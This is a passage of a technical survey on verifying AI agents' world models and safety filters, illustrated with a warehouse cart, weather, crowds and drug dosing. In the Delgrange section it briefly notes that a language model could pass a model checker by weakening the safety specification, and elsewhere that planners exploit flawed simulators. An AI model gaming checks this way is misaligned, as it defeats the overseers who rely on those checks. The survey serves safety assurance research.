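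*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) reduces the need for such improvisation by giving the agent several models. The agent takes only actions that are safe in all of them and drops any model that an observation contradicts. Suppose these are the dry-road and wet-road models from the earlier example, with braking of 5 and 3 m/s². At 10 m/s and 18 m from the obstacle, the dry-road model permits acceleration, but the wet-road model requires 18.35 m, so the filter blocks acceleration. If the cart now brakes for a tenth of a second and loses 0.5 m/s, the agent can drop the wet-road model, which predicted a loss of 0.3 m/s. From then on, only the dry-road condition applies. The agent can run such tests deliberately if every remaining model permits them.

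The method's safety proof assumes that one of the original models is accurate and that every state has at least one action that is safe in all the remaining models. In a test with simulated cruise control, an unknown factor changed the effect of the car's acceleration but stayed constant within each training episode. The agent had no crashes in 1,000 episodes, compared with 204 with the 2018 method, and it earned more reward. However, the true factor was among the agent's candidates, which nobody can ensure for a real road.

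The cart could also drop the wet-road model on a dry stretch of floor and then reach a puddle. In another experiment, Fulton and Platzer restored the full set of models after a car passed an intersection and approached a pedestrian crossing. The cart could restore its models at every doorway, but its engineers would have to know where the floor might change. If observations rule out every model, Fulton and Platzer suggest using an unverified model as a last resort, which gives up the guarantee.

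### What filters miss, and what they cost

A filter protects only against harms that its formal model represents. The shield for Seaquest enforced rules about oxygen and surfacing, but not about the enemies that can destroy the submarine. The cart's filter would approve a hard stop that throws boxes off the front. The log of such an accident would show that every action passed the check. Engineers can add the boxes to the model, but each addition makes the proof harder and usually makes the filter intervene more often.

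The filter also needs the current state as input. In Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the game's internal state directly. A real cart must rely on its sensors. If the distance sensor in the earlier example had shown 13 m when the obstacle was 12.5 m away, the filter would have made the same decisions, and the cart would have hit the obstacle at about 1.9 m/s. Subtracting a known maximum error, as described earlier, doesn't help when a network fails to recognise an obstacle in a camera image, because that error has no maximum. Fulton and Platzer describe the formal specification of correct perception as an open problem.

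Sometimes no available action passes the filter. Suppose the engineers set α to 10 so that the filter intervenes as late as possible. At 10 m/s and 11.4 m from the obstacle, the highest acceleration the inequality allows is 2 m/s². But the inequality assumes continuous control, and the cart can change its acceleration only every tenth of a second. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for that long, it ends up 1.4 cm too close to the obstacle to stop in time. The inequality then requires braking at 5.07 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 5. The optimisation problem has no solution, so the engineers must have programmed a default response, such as full braking. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses such conflicts between safety and the limits of the motors or brakes. For systems with linear equations,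 it provides a way to certify a region in which the filter always has a solution. Two safety rules can also conflict, for example if a forklift is following so closely that it would hit the cart if the cart braked.

Filters can also stop an agent from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar, and its planner always steers straight towards the goal. The filter cancels the forward movement, nothing pushes the robot to either side, and it stays in front of the pillar indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, as well as endless loops and paths that never settle. A planner that includes the filter in its rollouts could find a way around the pillar, because the simulated robot would also get stuck on the straight route.

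Finally, the filter has to finish calculating on time. The proof for the cart assumes that no more than a tenth of a second passes between decisions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a simplex system is safe only if the decision module and the backup run in every control cycle, and that an operating system fault could stop either of them. Wabersich and colleagues offer a faster, trained approximation of their filter, but their guarantee covers only the exact version. An engineer could recover some assurance by checking each approximate answer against the safety condition before using it, since checking a command is usually easier than finding one.

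The published comparisons cover simple settings, such as a grid, a water tank and two cars in a lane, where engineers can write down everything that matters for safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) argues that shields and related methods still depend on an accurate model of the safety-relevant part of the world, require fully known equations of motion, or fail to scale to large problems. Engineers can accurately model what matters for safety for a warehouse cart if braking distance is the only concern, but they probably can't for a robot that handles unfamiliar objects around people, however good its simulator is.

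## Building simulators that can themselves be verified

A safety filter uses a second model because nobody can prove much about the planner's simulator. Instead, several groups have tried to build a single model that is fast enough for planning and transparent enough to verify. Some have a language model write the simulator as a program. Others prove a limit on the error of numerical code, measure the error of a learned model, or include an image generator in a proof.

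### World models written as programs

A language model can predict what an action will do, but it makes a new prediction at every step, and any of them may be wrong. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) have the language model write a Python program that predicts the next state. The agent then plans by running the program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that planning this way takes little compute because it needs no further calls to the language model.

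The WorldCoder agent represents the world as a list of objects with names and positions. It records what each of its actions does, and after at least ten actions GPT-4 writes one function to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. If the program gets any recorded step wrong, GPT-4 receives the failed cases and revises the code, up to 50 times. Tang and colleagues tested the agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. WorldCoder learned from far fewer actions than deep reinforcement learning, which took more than a million steps to learn a two-box version. Tang and colleagues report that the agent can also adapt to a new environment by editing its old code.

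The program must also meet a condition its designers call optimism, which requires it to contain at least one plan that earns a reward. An agent that has to open a door but hasn't found the key might assume that touching the key is rewarded, and go looking for it. This helps the agent explore a puzzle, but it is a bad way to choose a model for a safety claim. Suppose a cart has recorded only gentle stops, which are consistent with both a dry floor and a wet one. If only the dry-floor program lets the cart deliver its load on time, optimism favours that program. Fulton and Platzer's agent, described earlier, instead takes only actions that are safe in every remaining model.

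*Twin* (2026) separates the two conditions. Its agent may act only on a program that reproduces every observed transition, and optimism affects only its planning and its search for goals. This stops the agent from using a program that contradicts its observations, but the dry-floor program would still pass.

WorldCoder also assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result and that the agent can see everything relevant. *CASSANDRA* (2026) drops the first assumption and uses recorded data to learn programs that include probabilities.

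### Programs that pass every test and are still wrong

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to ten games, four of them invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the written rules and five recorded games, and wrote a Python program from them. Each recorded move tested whether the program gave the correct next state, legal moves, rewards and observations. Gemini revised the program until it passed every test or the budget ran out. To choose a move, the agent ran 1,000 simulations in the program. In nine of the ten games, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. In the five games without hidden information, it played about as well as an agent that had the true game code.

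Lehrach and colleagues then compared the programs' predictions with 10,000 transitions from new games. The program for Hand of War, one of the invented games, had passed every test but predicted only 98.1% of the new transitions correctly. If such errors were spread evenly, about 31% of 20-move rollouts would contain at least one. But errors in a program tend to cluster, because a missing rule causes errors whenever it applies, and only then.

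Complicated rules made the errors worse. After 500 calls to Gemini, the program for Gin Rummy, which has intricate scoring, still failed some of its original tests. Programs are also harder to test when information is missing. In one version of the experiment, the recordings contained only what a single player could see. For a bargaining game, the code that infers the hidden information passed all its original tests but only 67% of tests from new games.

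The paper calls the programs "verifiable", but adds that the benefits depend on the programs being correct. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) similarly assumes that a search algorithm can use a generated program immediately, as long as the program's rules are correct.

### What "verified" means in world-time compute

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a preprint led by the company Quome, describes how to check each program before using it. A person lists the variables, the actions, the rules in plain language and some invariants, such as "the number of bugs is never negative". A language model then writes the program. The software accepts the program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking an invariant. A second language model can also compare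 the program with the rules. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that passing these checks doesn't prove that the program follows the rules.

The cart example shows how a wrong program could pass invariant checks. Suppose the invariants are that speed is never negative and that the distance to the obstacle never grows. In each 0.1 s step, the program reduces the speed and then moves the cart at the lower speed. From 10 m/s, the simulated cart stops in 9.5 m, while the real one needs 10 m. The program never breaks either invariant, but a planner that relied on it could drive the cart into an obstacle.

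The study's figures confirm that the check is weak. The check accepted all 15 programs written by a small language model (3 billion parameters), but on average those programs answered only 87% of a separate set of test cases correctly.

The best programs, however, were very accurate. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs for three small worlds: a software team with a backlog and bugs, a shared orchard, and a queue of patients. These programs predicted all 24 test rollouts of 20 steps perfectly. The same language model got none of the 24 right when it predicted one step at a time. In the software world, the program ran about 15,000 steps per second, while the language model took three seconds per step.

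The table shows a further comparison on two worlds. The learned models each had 10,000 recorded transitions, while the program's author had the written rules.

| World model | Correct predictions in the normal range | Correct predictions at ten times that range | Rollouts with no error | Score when used for planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program written from the rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.5 |
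| Lookup of the most similar recorded case | 100% | 0% | 77% | 5.7 |
| Neural network | 70% | 0% | 19% | −2.6 |
| Linear formula | 46% | 0% | 19% | −7.4 |

Much of the program's advantage comes from giving the language model the rules. When the model saw only recorded transitions, its programs were right in 43% of cases, hardly better than a neural network's 40% in the normal range. At ten times that range, the programs did just as well, while the network got nothing right. Larger language models did not improve on 43% because the recordings came from random actions, which rarely produced the situations that reveal the hardest rule. In a related test, an agent that chose informative actions identified all five hidden rules after 11 transitions on average, while random actions never identified two of them.

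Accuracy also fell as the number of interacting rules grew. With four rules, the 7-billion-parameter model's programs were right in every test case. With eight rules they were right in 53%, and with 16 in only 15%. That model is small by current standards, so a stronger one could probably handle more rules. Another way to find errors is to have language models write several programs and check where their outputs differ. This caught every error among 30 programs, but it would miss a mistake that most of the programs shared, such as the same misreading of an ambiguous rule.

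"World-time compute" in the title refers to using such programs to train language models. Schwoebel and colleagues trained models on 60 simulated medical specialties and tested their diagnoses on 20 others. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 37% to 66%, while the largest model's rose from 78% to 81%, which could be chance. In a harder version, they replaced correct diagnoses in the training data with plausible wrong ones. As the share of wrong diagnoses rose from none to all, accuracy fell from 35% to 19%. An undetected error in a simulator could therefore spread to every agent trained on it.

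Schwoebel and colleagues restrict the method to worlds that people can describe with named variables and explicit rules, because otherwise the language model would have nothing to translate and the check would have nothing to test. The method can therefore handle the cart's distance and speed but not its camera images. When the researchers tried a related training method on a visual puzzle that requires finding a concept in photographs, the results stayed at chance. They say any remaining error lies in the specification and in perception.

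Engineers can at least prove properties of this kind of program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, lists formal verification among the advantages of writing the model as code. A theorem prover could show that the number of bugs never falls below zero from any possible state, instead of checking a few test cases. If the program simulates continuous motion, engineers also need to know how far its arithmetic can deviate from the equations.

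### Proofs about numerical code

The cart program that predicts a stop in 9.5 m is off by *bT*²/2, or 2.5 cm, in each braking step, which adds up to 50 cm over 20 steps. Once an engineer has proved this, she can move every predicted stopping point forward by 50 cm and use the program safely, within the limits of its equations. Steps of one millisecond would reduce the error to 5 mm. But the computer also rounds the result of nearly every calculation, and smaller steps mean more rounding.

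In *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*, Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2013) proved limits on both kinds of error for a short C program that simulates a wave in one dimension. They annotated the program to state what each part had to achieve, and the tool Frama-C turned these annotations into theorems. Automatic provers handled some of the theorems, and the researchers proved others in the theorem prover Coq. Adding up the worst possible rounding error at each step would have given a total too large to be useful, so they had to show that the rounding errors largely cancel out. The finished proof, which is many times longer than the program, limits the difference between the program's output and the exact solution, provided that the solution is smooth enough.

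Fabian Immler's *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (2018) describes a solver whose correctness proof covers many differential equations, so a user can give it a new equation without repeating the proof. The solver computes an enclosure of all possible solutions, much as the reachability tools described earlier do. Immler proved in the theorem prover Isabelle that its method is correct, including its rounding. He used it to confirm the long computation behind Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air currents, behave chaotically. The work was part of a doctoral thesis and required formal proofs of a good deal of the theory of differential equations.

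Neither proof covers friction or contact between objects. Anyone who wants the same assurance for a robot's gripper would have to redo much of the work, perhaps with help from AI systems that write proofs.

### Learned models with a measured error

If nobody can write down the rules, engineers can learn a model from data and try to measure how much it differs from reality. The model is usually a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

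Suppose such a model sorts every situation the cart can meet into a finite number of states, without putting crashes and safe situations in the same state, and the cart's policy sees only these states. An engineer can imagine running the real cart and the model side by side, with the same actions. If their probabilities for the next state differ by at most *ε*, she can pair up the outcomes so that the two end up in matching states with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*. As with the model errors discussed earlier, the chances of a mismatch add up to at most *nε* over *n* decisions. Until a mismatch occurs, either both have crashed or neither has, so their collision probabilities can't differ by more than *nε*.

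For example, a 20-second trip has 200 decisions. If *ε* is one in 100,000, the collision probability in the model differs from the real one by at most 0.2 percentage points. If a probabilistic model checker finds a 0.1% chance of a collision in the model, the real chance is at most 0.3%.

The engineer still has to measure *ε*. If the model predicts one definite next state each time, she can count its mistakes. By the 3/*n* formula, 300,000 randomly chosen decisions without a mistake, or a little over eight hours of driving, would be enough to bound *ε* at one in 100,000. If the model predicts probabilities, a single outcome can't prove it wrong, so she has to compare predicted frequencies with observed ones, which takes more data.

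Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez developed this approach for trained agents in 2022. Their method compresses an agent's observations into a finite set of states, learns a model of how those states change, and estimates error bounds from samples. They tested it on small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

The measured error is an average over the situations the agent meets, and those can change when its policy changes. Delgrange's 2026 proposal for "foundation world models" gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. Suppose the robot used the shortcut on one trip in 1,000, and the model was wrong about it half the time. The shortcut would add only 0.05 percentage points to the chance of an error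 on an average trip. If a new policy used the shortcut on every trip, that chance would rise to at least 50%, but the error measured under the old policy would not reveal the increase.

Delgrange proposes updating the error estimate while the agent learns. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it, and the planner would look fewer steps ahead where the model was unreliable. He wants to build on safe policy improvement, a method that accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one in every model consistent with the data. The method works for small problems with fixed datasets. Researchers have proved similar theorems for deep learning, but according to Delgrange these have not yet led to practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

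The proposal also covers what happens when a robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor. A language model would revise the task's specification and write a program that models the new situation in PRISM, a language for probabilistic model checkers. The checker would look for violations, and the language model would correct the program until it passed. Unlike the tests in world-time compute, the checker would cover every state of the modeled situation. But the language model could make the check pass by weakening the specification, so a person would have to approve any change to a safety rule.

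Delgrange published these ideas in a conference track for speculative proposals. Existing work shows that engineers can learn a model, measure its error and transfer a guarantee for a fixed policy in small environments. Nobody has yet shown that engineers can maintain the guarantee while an agent continues to learn in a busy warehouse.

### Generated camera images inside a proof

In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state of the world in a program, and a video model turns that state into pictures. An assessor might be able to prove properties of the program, but would need a different method to check the pictures.

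In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) built a verifiable simulator for a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. Proving a property for every possible image is infeasible, and most combinations of pixels would never come from a camera. So they trained a second network to generate a runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few extra numbers that vary the image's appearance, and connected its output to the input of the steering network. The combined network takes only a few numbers and returns a steering command, which makes it small enough for existing verifiers.

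The verifier calculated the range of steering commands for each small region of positions and headings, across all permitted values of the extra numbers. The researchers then used reachability analysis to find where those commands could take the aircraft, and proved that the controller keeps it on the runway and steers it towards the centre line.

The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, because the verifier never considers any others. Suppose the cart's engineers use the same method with a generator trained on photographs of a dry floor, and its extra numbers control brightness and blur. No combination of these numbers produces a puddle that reflects the ceiling lights, so the proof doesn't show what the controller would do if it saw one. The generator must also match images to positions correctly. If it draws an obstacle 12 m away the way a real one looks at 11 m,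 the proof covers a controller that reacts to the obstacle earlier than the real one would.

Katz and colleagues measured how many plausible images their generator could reproduce closely. Even if it covered 99% of the cart's camera frames, a cart that takes ten frames per second would see one outside the proof every ten seconds on average. Many of these frames would be harmless, but the proof does not show which. If the generator also produces unrealistic images, a single one that confuses the controller can make the whole proof fail. The runway images came from a flight simulator, so applying the proof to a real aircraft would require further evidence that its camera sees similar images.

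### Certifying the model behind an agent's choices

Some agents have no separate simulator to inspect, only a policy that pursues whatever goal people give it. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give such an agent a series of choices between two goals to work out what it implicitly predicts.

Suppose a door opens with a probability of 0.73 when the cart pushes it. The assessor gives the agent nine attempts and lets it choose between two goals, such as opening the door exactly six times or exactly seven. Seven is the better choice if the probability is above 0.7. In general, *r* + 1 is better than *r* if the probability is above (*r* + 1)/10. An agent that predicts the door correctly prefers seven to both six and eight. Its choices show that it treats the probability as between 0.7 and 0.8, so the assessor estimates it as 0.75.

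With *n* attempts, the range is 1/(*n* + 1) wide. Real agents make mistakes, so Lu and colleagues allow the agent to fall short of the best possible success rate on these goals by a fraction *δ*. If the true probability is *P*, the error of the estimate is then at most

1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)) + *δP*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2*δ*)

With 100 attempts, this is at most 0.8 percentage points if *δ* is 1%, and at most 3.7 if *δ* is 10%.

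The certificate covers one transition at a time, such as a door opening when pushed. Lu and colleagues prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal cannot stay within a fixed *δ* for goals of every length, so a certificate for the whole world is unrealistic to expect. They also prove that an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its model. If an agent performs badly, one can always construct a false world in which the same behaviour would count as good.

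For this reason, the procedure needs the true probability, or a reliable estimate from logs, tests or a trusted simulator. It certifies a transition only if the true value lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. In a simulated grid with 20 states, certified estimates were more accurate than uncertified ones, but the procedure had selected them for agreeing with the truth, which limits what the experiments can show.

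In a more informative test, the researchers used a maze with 625 squares, placing a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent took a nearly optimal route to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to reach the pen and paper. The certificates therefore helped predict where its plans would work. Like the theorems, the test assumed a finite number of states that the agent could observe completely.

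Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions, where an agent may fail because its model is wrong or because it plans badly. The cart's assessor could use the method to check whether the agent correctly predicts how often the cart's wheels slip on a wet ramp, but only after someone has measured the actual slip rate.

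## Scaling to complex domains

The guarantees described so far mostly concern small systems. The cart has two variables, and Lu and colleagues' maze had 625 squares. A power grid, a storm or a human body has far more variables, and the work needed for a proof and for a simulation grows in different ways as variables are added.

### What each extra variable costs

Suppose an engineer divides each variable's range into ten intervals and checks every combination. The cart's distance and speed give 100 combinations, six variables give a million, and twelve give a trillion. A computer that checks a million combinations per second needs one second for six variables, about 12 days for twelve, and more than 30,000 years for eighteen. Jeannin and colleagues' eight-day check of the ACAS X table would have taken 80 days with one more variable of ten values.

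The number of random runs needed does not grow with the number of variables. Under the 3/*n* formula, the assessor needs 3.0 million trips without a collision whether the simulator tracks two variables or two million, because the assessor records only whether each trip ended in a collision.

However, each run may take longer. Going from two carts to 50 raises the number of pairs that could collide from one to 1,225, and every cart may react to the others. If a run takes a second instead of a millisecond, 3.0 million runs take one computer 35 days instead of 50 minutes.

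Random runs also tend to miss rare failures. A crash that requires six independent conditions, each with a probability of one in ten, happens on one trip in a million. If it requires twelve, it happens on one in a trillion, and random runs will almost never produce it. But a saboteur, or a planner that searches for unusual plans, can bring about all twelve conditions on purpose. Methods for estimating rare failures help only if the assessor has some idea where to look.

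The largest hidden problem is error in the model itself. Suppose developers train a simulator on a million recorded situations, spread evenly over the possibilities. With six variables, about 63% of the cells contain at least one recording. With twelve, at most one cell in a million does. Coverage is seldom this poor in practice, because real recordings cluster in the situations that matter most and a network can often fill gaps between them. But the assessor's 3.0 million runs all take place inside the simulator, so she cannot use them to find its errors. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated.

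### How proofs avoid the grid

An invariant makes the grid unnecessary, because the condition *v*² ≤ 2*Bd* covers every distance and speed at once. Some invariants stay just as short when the system grows. A thousand weights joined by frictionless springs have 2,000 variables but only one total energy. No weight can have more than that total, so one line of algebra gives a speed limit for all of them. The limit becomes weaker, though. A thousand weights like the one described earlier have 20 joules between them, and the proof must allow for one weight having all of it and moving at 6.3 m/s, instead of at most 20 cm/s.

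Engineers can also prove something about each part of a system and combine the results. Fifty carts have 100 variables, so a grid would need 10¹⁰⁰ cells. Suppose a traffic controller reserves a separate stretch of track for each cart, and each cart treats the end of its stretch as an obstacle. The engineers already have the proof for one cart, so they only need to prove that reservations never overlap. Adding a fifty-first cart requires no new proof. However, this method uses more track. A cart that keeps rolling at 10 m/s needs at least 11 metres reserved ahead of it, whereas a cart following another with identical brakes could safely stay little more than a metre behind.

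This works because each cart depends on the others only to stay within their own stretches. The parts of a power grid depend on each other much more. When one line fails, its current moves to the remaining lines almost instantly. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A proof about one region has to assume a limit on the current its neighbours may send through it. A limit high enough to hold during a failure like that would probably require a lot of expensive capacity that sits unused the rest of the time.

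The operator's options also multiply, since forty switches, each open or closed, have about a trillion combinations. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) cites this as one reason shields and control barrier functions are hard to apply directly to grids. It proposes a design in which a learned component reasons at an abstract level while a separate mechanism enforces safety locally. According to the paper, this structure lets the system work on grids of other sizes without retraining.

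Abstraction removes details that aren't needed to check a claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses PRISM to check the mission of a robot that measures radiation. The model tracks the robot's progress through a list of waypoints, its battery level, the radiation readings and the mode of its safety controller. With ten waypoints, 100 battery levels, three radiation levels and three modes, such a model would have only 9,000 states. Each step also has a probability, *p*_err, that the robot enters a forbidden zone. This one number stands for the steering, the wheels, the floor and everything else the model leaves out. PRISM can calculate exactly how *p*_err affects the mission, but someone still has to measure *p*_err.

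Some systems have no known short invariant, clean division into parts or safe simplification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of a British research programme on mathematical guarantees, Ammann accepts that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. She considers neural certificates a promising alternative. But checking a certificate still requires covering the whole region of states, and the regions in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers had only two to six dimensions.

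### Weather

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the programme, asked for problems with "a lot of moving parts" but no unsolved science in its 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*. The problems had to be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", which ruled out those where small errors in the starting data overwhelm the forecast. Weather is predictable in this sense a few days ahead but not a few months ahead, although the call listed weather prediction among the areas ARIA was exploring.

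Meteorologists have well-understood equations for how air and heat move. A physical forecasting model solves them approximately for boxes of air several kilometres wide. For anything smaller than a box, including most clouds, it uses simplified formulas that scientists have tuned to observations. The model is therefore also an approximate simulator. Halving the width of the boxes takes about eight times as much computation, because the model has four times as many columns of air and must take twice as many time steps.

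In weather forecasting, a sound enclosure (a range guaranteed to contain the true value) would soon be too wide to be useful. If small errors double every two days, an uncertainty of 0.1°C grows to 12.8°C in two weeks, which covers most of the temperatures a city could expect at that time of year. Forecasters instead run a model many times from slightly different starting states and report the fraction of runs in which it rains.

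Learned models now forecast weather faster than physical models and, by the usual measures, better. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2024) describes GenCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on four decades of past weather. It predicts more than 80 variables at about a million points around the globe. On weather from 2019, it beat the leading physical ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. One 15-day forecast took eight minutes on a single specialised chip. ECMWF put its own learned model into daily operation alongside its physical model in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% over the physical model on some measures.

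Learned weather models still depend on physical ones. GenCast was trained on ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with ECMWF's physical model, and each new forecast starts from a similar combination. A learned forecaster may also fail on events stronger than any in its training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, published in PNAS. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an earlier learned forecaster, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, and another excluded every cyclone of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. They then tested them on category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast these storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker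 ones. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so an assessor who looked only at average scores could not have known that one of them would fail in the most dangerous storms. A physical model does not need past examples of storms of a given strength, because its equations for moving air also apply to strong winds, though its tuned cloud formulas might be inaccurate for such storms. Sun and colleagues expect their result to apply to other learned forecasters, because these learn in a similar way, but they tested only FourCastNet and only cyclones.

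### People

Nobody has equations that predict what a warehouse worker will do next. An engineer can build a model that allows everything a person could physically do, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, or one that imitates what people usually do.

Suppose a worker can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. The cart needs about 2.1 seconds to stop from 10 m/s, including the time to its next decision, and in that time the worker could cover 4.2 metres. To guarantee that it stops before reaching her, the cart must slow down whenever someone ahead is within 4.2 metres of the track, which in a busy aisle would be all the time. At 1 m/s the cart stops in about 0.3 seconds and has to account only for people within 60 cm of the track, but deliveries take ten times as long.

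Crowds make this worse. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how a robot in a dense crowd can decide that every way forward is unsafe, and stop. People get through crowds because they make room for each other. If a model allows every possible human movement, a proof can't rely on this, because it must also hold when people don't make room.

Engineers can narrow the model by assuming that people behave reasonably. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets limits on behavior such as how hard the car in front may brake, and defines the distance a following car must keep. This lets the car drive at normal speeds, but the engineers then prove only that the car does not cause a collision, not that it is never in one. The car can still kill someone who runs into the road when the model assumes they won't.

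A simulator with imitated people can estimate how often people step onto the track. But it imitates people from recordings, which contain few dangerous cases. If a worker runs across the track on one crossing in 50,000, there is a 67% chance that 20,000 recorded crossings include no such case. The recorded workers may also have been reacting to human forklift drivers, with whom they could make eye contact. And a planner can exploit imitated people just as it exploits imitated physics. If the simulated workers always jump aside, the planner will learn that it doesn't need to brake for them.

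An engineer would sensibly use both the proof and the simulator for the cart. The proof can cover low-speed contact near people, where the physical limits are not too restrictive. The simulator can show whether workers find the cart so slow or jerky that they start to step around its sensors.

### Biology

Engineers do have a usable formal model in a few areas of biology. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verified a neural network that chooses antibiotic doses. They proved that its dosing never exceeds the upper limit of the therapeutic range, however long treatment lasts.

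A simple version of such a proof works like the one for the cart. Suppose the limit is 30 mg per litre of blood, and a dose of 1,000 mg raises the concentration by 20 mg per litre. Between doses the concentration only falls. If it starts within the limit and the controller never gives a dose that would push it over, it always stays within the limit.

The controller needs the drug's concentration before each dose. Suppose it calculates this by assuming that the patient's kidneys halve the concentration every six hours. Twelve hours after a peak of 30, it calculates a concentration of 7.5, so another 1,000 mg would raise it to 27.5. If the patient's kidneys are failing and the concentration halves only every twelve hours, the concentration is still 15 and the same dose raises it to 35. As with the wet road, the proof is correct but rests on a false assumption. A blood test before each dose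 would reveal the error.

For most biological harms, nobody can name a quantity to measure, such as a number that would guarantee a new protein is harmless if it stayed below a set limit. ARIA required problems to be "known in principle", which excluded fields where scientists lack a shared understanding of the main mechanisms or cannot observe them in enough detail. The biological problems on its list, such as tuning the bioreactors that produce vaccines and running clinical trials, mostly concern the processes around living things.

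Simulators are currently no safer a choice. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep learning models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers alter one or two genes. None did better than deliberately simple methods. For pairs of genes, one of these methods just added the two separate effects, ignoring any interaction between the genes, which is where an assessor would expect surprises. Newer models may do better, but showing that would require laboratory experiments on combinations nobody has tried.

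### Will AI make formal models cheap?

Formal verification has always been labor-intensive. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one and a half lines per person per working day. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

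AI systems are well suited to finding proofs, which is the slow part, because the proof checker rejects any wrong proof they write. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf language models wrote programs and proved them correct for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which is used for Rust programs, and 27% in the theorem prover Lean. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that a team at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

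The zlib result is better evidence than benchmark scores because zlib is real, widely used software. But a program that copied every file without compressing it would satisfy the same theorem. Someone still has to notice this gap and add the missing requirement to the specification. The benchmark did not test that skill because it supplied the specifications. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system, at scale, is still hard.

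Physical models need empirical facts as well as proofs. Physicists have begun to formalise their theories in Lean, for example in the open library PhysLean, which includes the quantum harmonic oscillator. An AI system could use such a library to check the derivation of a braking formula, but engineers would still need to run just as many braking tests to measure how the brakes perform.

AI could also draft the models, but people would then have to review them. At ten minutes per assumption, an expert would need about a working year to review an AI-written grid model with 10,000 assumptions. Ammann expects trust to depend on the specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proofs. Part of her programme funds tools that help people audit both by pointing out hidden assumptions and unexpected cases.

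Making proofs easier to produce would therefore help most where measurement is already easy or unnecessary. It would remove most of the work of adding loose boxes or a second sensor to the formal model of the cart. It would help less with a virus, where finding the proof is not the main difficulty.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, with £59 million of funding, was the most direct attempt to build verified world models for complex physical systems. Dalrymple, who also led the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, wrote the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Under his "gatekeeper" plan, advanced AI would help experts write a mathematical model of part of the world, and people would audit every change to it. An AI agent could operate only with a proof that its probability of causing harm in that model was below an agreed limit. In one of his examples,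 the limit was a one in 10,000 chance of harming anybody who would have been unharmed if the agent had done nothing.

The programme was meant to demonstrate this by its end in at least one domain worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, and to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. Dalrymple hoped success would convince governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards.

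The work had three parts. The first built modelling languages and proof tools. The second, with £18 million, was to develop the machine learning. The third funded applications, with £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects and then a little over £8 million for two to four larger ones.

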